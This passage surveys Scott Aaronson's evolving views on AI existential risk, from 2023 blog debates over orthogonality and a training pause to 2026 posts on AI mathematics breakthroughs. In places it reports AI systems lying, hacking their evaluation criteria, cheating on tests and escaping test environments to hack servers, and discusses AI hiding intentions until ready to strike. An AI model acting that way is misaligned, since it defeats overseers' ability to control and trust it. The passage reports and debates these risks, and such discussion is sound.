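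Aaronson reasoned that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, education would be good only for people who already share our values, and would make everyone else more dangerous. But he believed that education also improves people's goals, and that it had led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He called the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis, and argued that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. Yudkowsky's paperclip-making AI would have mastered moral philosophy in order to deceive humans, and Aaronson doubted that it would never use that knowledge to question its own goal.

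Joshua Zelinsky pointed out that education may improve people's goals because of how human brains work, in which case its effects on people tell us little about other minds. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky similarly objected that all the evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent times, a lot of culture. He added that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goals and still keep them, because the result of reflection depends on its starting point. Another commenter, RobertW, noted that an AI able to master human ethics could also invent and master any number of other value systems.

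Aaronson replied that he had never denied that such a machine was possible. His claim was about the minds people are likely to build, which he expected to be more like GPT, learning about the world and how to behave in the same process. He said he could offer only evidence from humans because he was much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone could learn about future AI just by thinking. But as dankane argued, a lack of better evidence is no reason to trust the human analogy. Aaronson agreed that he was far from confident.

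Aaronson's narrower claim is easier to defend, and he had support from Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who had published a similar case with Ben Edelman in November 2022. Barak saw no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to pursue a single goal obsessively, since even the AIs of 2023 didn't. He also doubted that an AI could hide its intentions perfectly until it was ready to strike. AI did nothing perfectly, he wrote under Aaronson's post, and image-recognition programs still made embarrassing mistakes after a decade of progress. If Barak was right, people would probably catch some failed deceptions before one succeeded. They would still have to recognise the warning and act on it. An AI with many goals could also treat people badly.

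Aaronson's historical argument was weaker. A commenter called Noah pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, for a government that purged its own intellectuals. Another, TGGP, thought the bigger side had simply won, as it had in the First World War. Tom Bouely named brilliant scientists who served bad causes, including Fritz Haber, who developed chemical weapons for Germany. Aaronson replied that the Allies still had better scientists. He also said he thought intelligence had nothing to do with kindness, but did have something to do with making sound moral decisions in unfamiliar situations. But many of the Allied scientists were refugees and, as a commenter called Quill wrote, wanting to be safe from the Nazis doesn't necessarily make someone more moral.

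A commenter called Lattice argued that AI would be even more dangerous if Aaronson were right that intelligent people tend to be more moral. In that case, people with great ability are more often moral, and AI gives the same ability to everybody else. Lattice predicted "a billion racist Shakespeares" well before the first superintelligence. The objection was awkward for Aaronson, who already worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

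Even if it takes effort to separate intelligence from good goals, people could do it by accident. Companies put huge effort into training AI, and if they specify its goals badly, that effort will train it to pursue the wrong goals. An AI also wouldn't have to be as strange as a paperclip maximiser to be dangerous. As TGGP wrote under Aaronson's post, humans have wiped out many other species by destroying their habitats, for their own benefit rather than out of malice. Aaronson had made the same comparison in 2022. An AI only as enlightened as people might do the same to us.

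Aaronson was also hopeful because he was, in his words, "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI devoted to wisdom wouldn't turn people into paperclips. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The commenter hnau asked why an intelligence that understood everything and needed nothing from Aaronson would share his values. Aaronson answered that if such an intelligence concluded he shouldn't exist, perhaps he should want not to exist. His answer is consistent, but it won't reassure anyone worried about whether people will survive.

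### The two figures of 2 per cent

Some readers also mistook the risk Aaronson would accept for his estimate of the risk. In the post before *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had introduced his "Faust parameter", the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 2 per cent. He hadn't said how likely a catastrophe was, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked why he thought the probability was "merely" 2 per cent.

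Aaronson replied that the answer depended on the question. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2 per cent, because of dangers such as nuclear war and runaway climate change, and he said AI had certainly not lowered it. In the 2022 thread, he had put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more, and said that if it happened, AI would more likely than not have played a role. Together those figures imply a chance of more than 8 per cent that humanity dies out with AI involved.

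But Aaronson expected AI to be involved in almost everything by then, so its involvement alone wouldn't mean much. He compared this to Donald Trump's election in 2016, in which Facebook's recommendation algorithm may have played a part, though most people wouldn't call it the main cause. So he gave his estimate of about 2 per cent for a narrower outcome, in which the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction.

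Critics objected to both numbers. Bouely called the Faust parameter "absolutely insane" and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson answered that the knowledge might let them live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. He reported that Mowshowitz found a Faust parameter of 2 per cent fine or even low, but thought the real risk was much higher.

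As for the estimate, dankane couldn't see how one loose analogy with human history could make anyone 98 per cent confident that AI wouldn't destroy civilisation. Aaronson had warned that any justification he gave might end in "made-up numbers". A few months earlier he had avoided giving a probability of doom, saying he cared more about the arguments than placing bets.

Aaronson favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution" because he gave the AI race a similar or even higher chance of playing a central role in saving humanity than in destroying it. He didn't base this decision on the Faust parameter. When a commenter, Shmi, asked what "extreme caution" meant, he said that his might look like "reckless abandon" to Yudkowsky. His conclusion also depended on his gloomy view of everything else, since AI can save humanity only if something else would have destroyed it. Quill wasn't sure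 what that something was, and doubted that more intelligence would solve humanity's actual problems.

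## What has Aaronson said about pausing AI, and what changed by 2026?

In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to scaling models such as GPT, by government order if necessary, so that safety research could catch up. The signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, who had argued the year before that scaling wasn't working. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the letter didn't go nearly far enough. He wanted a complete shutdown until somebody solved alignment, with military strikes on data centres if needed, and he considered the shutdown more important than preventing nuclear war.

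Readers asked for a response, and Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, gave a mixed one. He was working at OpenAI, the letter's most obvious target, and said he was answering strictly for himself. He thought it "far from absurd" to treat AI with extreme caution, and he could imagine it one day needing the same safeguards as nuclear weapons. One major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. But first he had four questions for the signers:

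1. Would the same reasoning have justified pausing the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet, since terrible people might misuse those too?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. Had the signers been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

Aaronson thought the Orthodox, Yudkowsky's school, could answer all four. They would say AI is unlike earlier inventions because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. A six-month pause is, in their view, far too short but better than nothing, and it will be safe to resume when people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad. They find GPT-4 terrifying because it is so impressive. Aaronson considered this position consistent but didn't share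 it. He could imagine GPT-5 leading to the death of his children, but he could just as easily imagine it saving the world from "various natural stupidities".

Aaronson was confused by the signers who still belittled GPT and dismissed talk of an apocalypse. He wanted them to say openly that people should also have paused the printing press to avert Europe's religious wars, and should have trusted governments to manage the pause. A friend in academic AI, also sceptical of doom, had given him a more modest reason for signing: researchers had started writing papers about the safety of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had made their work obsolete within months. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. The friend's point is better than the joke suggests, because the research on existing systems that Aaronson favoured can't do much good if each system is out of date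 before anyone has finished studying it.

### The commenters' answers

Aaronson had invited readers to change his mind. A commenter called Damian, who was ambivalent about the letter and didn't think AI was bound to kill everyone, tried hardest. Damian wouldn't have paused radio as it really developed, but would have if ten vacuum tubes had picked up signals from anywhere on Earth, a hundred had transcribed the thoughts of mammals, a thousand had transcribed everyone's thoughts, and nobody had understood why. On this view, the reason to pause is fast progress that nobody can explain or control, a reason that doesn't apply to the printing press.

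Damian also proposed resuming once researchers have built something like a fire alarm, a way to tell whether going further would create an immediate danger. That requires much less than a mathematical explanation of why an AI is safe, so a person needn't be Orthodox to argue coherently for a pause. People would still have to agree on whether the alarm worked. In a second comment, Damian argued that AI companies should pause for practice, because nobody should test a sprinkler system for the first time in a burning building. That may be the best argument for a pause as short as six months, since companies could learn how to stop even if researchers discovered nothing.

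Hans Holander responded to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that current AI was dangerous because it combined real abilities with unreliability, like an unreliable airliner approved for mass travel. Aaronson had teased the signers that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer. But a slightly better airliner can kill more people than a bad one if many more people fly in it.

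Alexis Hunt would have chosen an 18-month pause, long enough for governments to write rules but short enough to make them hurry. Hunt thought governments should regulate what AI does, for example in hiring, and leave scaling alone. Hunt also criticised Aaronson for waiting for a tragedy, and predicted that AI would cause "a lot of statistics" but few disasters that anyone could properly blame on it.

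Another commenter, Pat, pointed out that a person could want a pause if doom and rescue were equally likely, rather than only if doom were a thousand times likelier. Aaronson replied that, for all he knew, the two were about equally likely or unlikely. Equal odds are a weak reason not to pause, because a pause only delays the rescue. His earlier figure of one in six for human extinction within a century is roughly 0.1 per cent per six months, compared with his 2 per cent for extinction with the AI race as a central cause. On those figures, a six-month pause would be worth the delay if it cut the AI risk by about a twentieth and did no other serious harm.

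A commenter called CB warned that an American pause would give China a six-month head start. Another, Henry Kautz, expected a government-imposed pause to turn into years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe. Aaronson answered CB that the letter calling for a pause was aimed mainly at a handful of leading companies, which could agree to stop voluntarily. A voluntary pause would partly meet Kautz's objection, since the government wouldn't impose it, but it wouldn't address CB's concern about China. A commenter called fred noted that the US government had already banned exports of the best AI chips to China, so it had a way to slow Chinese companies down.

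Aaronson didn't come down on either side. In April 2023, in *Quips are what I've got*, he disclaimed any settled view on a pause.

### The 2025 book and SB 1047

Two years later, Aaronson was much more willing to say what governments should do. His 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was named after a new book by Yudkowsky and his collaborator Nate Soares. Aaronson had seen a draft of the book and urged everyone who cares about the future to read it. He wrote that AIs were already lying to people in pursuit of a goal and hacking the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned decades before, and that AI companies were racing each other and dropping their safety commitments when these got in the way.

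Aaronson still wasn't "nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares. He remained unsure whether the orthogonality thesis holds in practice, and he again expected bottlenecks, this time in the book's scenario where nanotechnology consumes the surface of the Earth within hours or days.

Aaronson had changed his view of what follows from partly accepting the case for AI doom. In 2023 he had asked why he should think AI vastly more likely to doom humanity than to rescue it. Now he wrote that readers who agreed with only a quarter of the book would probably finish it convinced, as he was, that governments should be more cautious and that citizens should press them if they weren't. When the mathematician John Baez joked that the book wouldn't have sold under the title *If Anyone Builds It, There's a Nonnegligible Chance That Everyone Dies*, Aaronson replied, "You or I could write that book!"

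Nick Drozd asked what a more cautious approach would involve, since the only concrete proposal he had heard was Yudkowsky's plan to attack data centres. Aaronson pointed to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he had supported and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. It would have made AI companies disclose their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and guard their models against espionage. It would also have made them liable for damage caused by models that cost more than about $100 million to train. Aaronson called these "bare-minimum, no-brainer proposals" and wanted something similar nationwide, though he saw no serious chance of it under the Trump administration.

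None of this would have paused AI development. Drozd quoted an earlier post in which Aaronson had conceded that the bill "does remarkably little". A commenter called Julian thought the safety plans would be useless, because companies could write plausible ones and officials couldn't judge them. Aaronson answered that a government with rules on reporting, liability and security would be in a better position once AI began to transform civilisation, and that it would have to build on them later. This is a reasonable case for the bill as a first step, but whether more follows depends on whether officials can understand what companies report, which Julian doubted.

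Drozd also argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheaply people could now build sophisticated models, so a law covering only the most expensive ones would soon fail to serve its purpose. Aaronson replied that DeepSeek's published costs left out the chips, and that the company had relied on the work of richer rivals. If he was right, such a law would still cover the models in which new abilities first appear, although cheaper copies would follow.

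A commenter called Del raised a harder problem, doubting that the world in its present state could regulate AI together. Aaronson answered that he had two children and felt obliged not to give up without a fight, but he didn't explain how an agreement could work. Del replied that this answer missed the main point. The book's title includes the word "anyone", and Del couldn't see how the United States would persuade China, Russia and India to hold back when the world hadn't managed to agree on climate change, which is far better understood.

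Other readers thought he had conceded too much. Evgenii complained that every story of AI catastrophe depends at some point on an AI that might as well be magic, and that governments shouldn't make policy based on what someone can imagine. OMG listed Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including that superhuman AI would need clever code and not much data. OMG considered stopping AI on such grounds a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. This objection is stronger against a shutdown than against SB 1047, whose requirements were light enough to be worth having even if the danger was small.

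Aaronson regretted not reaching his new position sooner. A commenter called matt doubted that it would have helped, arguing that ten years of early thinking about alignment had achieved nothing significant. Aaronson partly agreed. He still stood by a question he had put to Yudkowsky's followers in 2008, "what exactly do you want me to do about it?", and added that Yudkowsky's warnings might have hastened the danger by helping to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. But Aaronson's praise for Paul Christiano's early work suggests that matt's verdict was too harsh.

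In the post, Aaronson also announced that he would debate Soares about orthogonality that weekend at LessOnline, a blogging conference in Berkeley. The day before the debate, he told matt that he was sceptical of strong forms of the orthogonality thesis but didn't think the answer was obvious. In February 2026 Aaronson hosted Soares at the University of Texas for a short talk about the book, followed by questions from the audience.

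### The warning signs that sceptics had asked for

Aaronson went further in September 2026. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say no superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They said the time to panic would be when signs appeared, such as AI agents escaping from containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AIs solving the great open problems of mathematics.

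Aaronson wrote that both signs had now appeared. OpenAI had just solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Its proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI agents had also broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers. Aaronson said his position was only the sceptical one of 2006, updated for the facts, and he wrote it as a long scream of capital As. He had no patience with people who denied that AI could do something and then, once it had, said nobody had ever denied it.

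The argument from consistency is strong against anyone who did ask for these signs, but weaker against someone like Evgenii, who wanted a scientific account of how the catastrophe would happen. The two signs are also evidence for different things. AI's success in mathematics shows that its abilities have grown much faster than Aaronson expected in 2008. It also makes it much harder to believe that superhuman AI is a century away, which was Kokotajlo's condition for accepting the Reform view. But a proof needs no laboratory or factory, so this success provides little evidence about the physical bottlenecks that Aaronson had always stressed.

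As evidence about behaviour, the escapes fit the old warning less neatly than the September post suggests. The sceptics had imagined agents in "fanatical pursuit of whatever strange goals they have". But Aaronson had noted in August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that the agents were "merely" trying to cheat on the tests they had been given, with no strange goals of their own. That is some comfort, but it also supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Aaronson added in August that so far nobody had died and no real-world infrastructure had been shut down or destroyed. By that account, there had not yet been the human tragedy that he said in 2023 might persuade him to support a pause.

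Aaronson wrote in September that Yudkowsky "was right about what the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes" would be, and that he himself had been wrong. This large concession concerns which problem matters most. Yudkowsky also believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, the chance of survival is negligible, whereas Aaronson still saw "enormous uncertainty" about the future. He wrote that it would depend on how well people direct AI's power towards human flourishing. In August he had doubted that this was "literally our last year alive".

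He did not call for a ban either. He encouraged mathematicians to move into alignment research, as the physicist Mike Winer had done. He also endorsed an open letter in which 25 Fields Medalists set out the values of human mathematics that they wanted to preserve. He did so partly because he worried about misaligned AI and wanted people to keep understanding what AI produces. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson described a future in which AI takes over much of people's work, and said he would accept it "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives.

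His alarm grew during the autumn. On 7 October, after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans still understood almost none of the proofs. By 20 November, Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. He didn't adopt the forecast as his own, which came up in a conversation with his wife about whether to fix a leaking pipe.

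Five days later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the week felt very much like how he had always imagined an AI singularity would begin. He hoped that, with luck, it would "merely" be a singularity for people who work on hard mathematical problems. In 2022 he had counted on physical limits to restrain AI for at least a century.

### Too much or too late?

Some readers saw no reason to change their minds about AI. In his June 2026 post *On hope*, Aaronson described commenters who said that AI had solved no important problems and had only produced heaps of garbage in which mathematicians found the occasional proof. They also said it would never touch the deep parts of mathematics, such as algebraic geometry. The October results, about four months later, included advances in algebraic geometry, contradicting the second claim. Aaronson chose which comments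 to publish, and may have given the weaker objections more attention than they deserved.

In November, under Aaronson's post on the Riemann hypothesis, a commenter called Mediocre Joe asked when AI would start on diseases and fusion reactors, since the proof "ain't going to pay the bills". The question is relevant to the debate about AI doom, though Joe wasn't arguing about that. Treatments and reactors have to work outside a computer, so progress on them would test Aaronson's old belief in physical bottlenecks far better than another theorem would.

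From the other side, a reader calling himself Fan of the Blog complained that nobody had believed his repeated predictions, including a bet that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had been more gracious about the 2025 book post. He wrote "Well said Scott!" but then quoted Scott Alexander's complaint that ten years earlier everyone had wanted to put off alignment work until real AIs existed, and leave it to the companies that made them.

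### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By 2026 the argument over a pause had moved from open letters to governments and the heads of AI companies. In June the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Fable, days after customers began using it. In *Never trust a T-Rex*, Aaronson saw this as punishment for Anthropic putting its principles ahead of obedience to President Trump. He noted that nobody proposed similar treatment for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro could almost certainly be made to behave just as dangerously. He expected the crackdown to drive away foreign researchers and help China without slowing the AI race.

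Aaronson also wrote that it went beyond anything that people worried about AI safety had proposed. That claim is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2023 article, which Aaronson himself had summarised. But the episode gave him a concrete reason to doubt that governments could be trusted to manage a pause, a doubt he had already raised in 2023.

In September Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In a sequel he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants to pause research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard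 to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland therefore has answers to two of the questions Aaronson asked in 2023. He thinks the slowdown has to last many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence, and he says what would justify resuming sooner. Aaronson took no position on Amodei's or Lifland's proposal in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* or in his November posts on the Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication. His alarm doesn't show whether he supports a pause, since Amodei and Lifland are both alarmed and still disagree about whether to pause.
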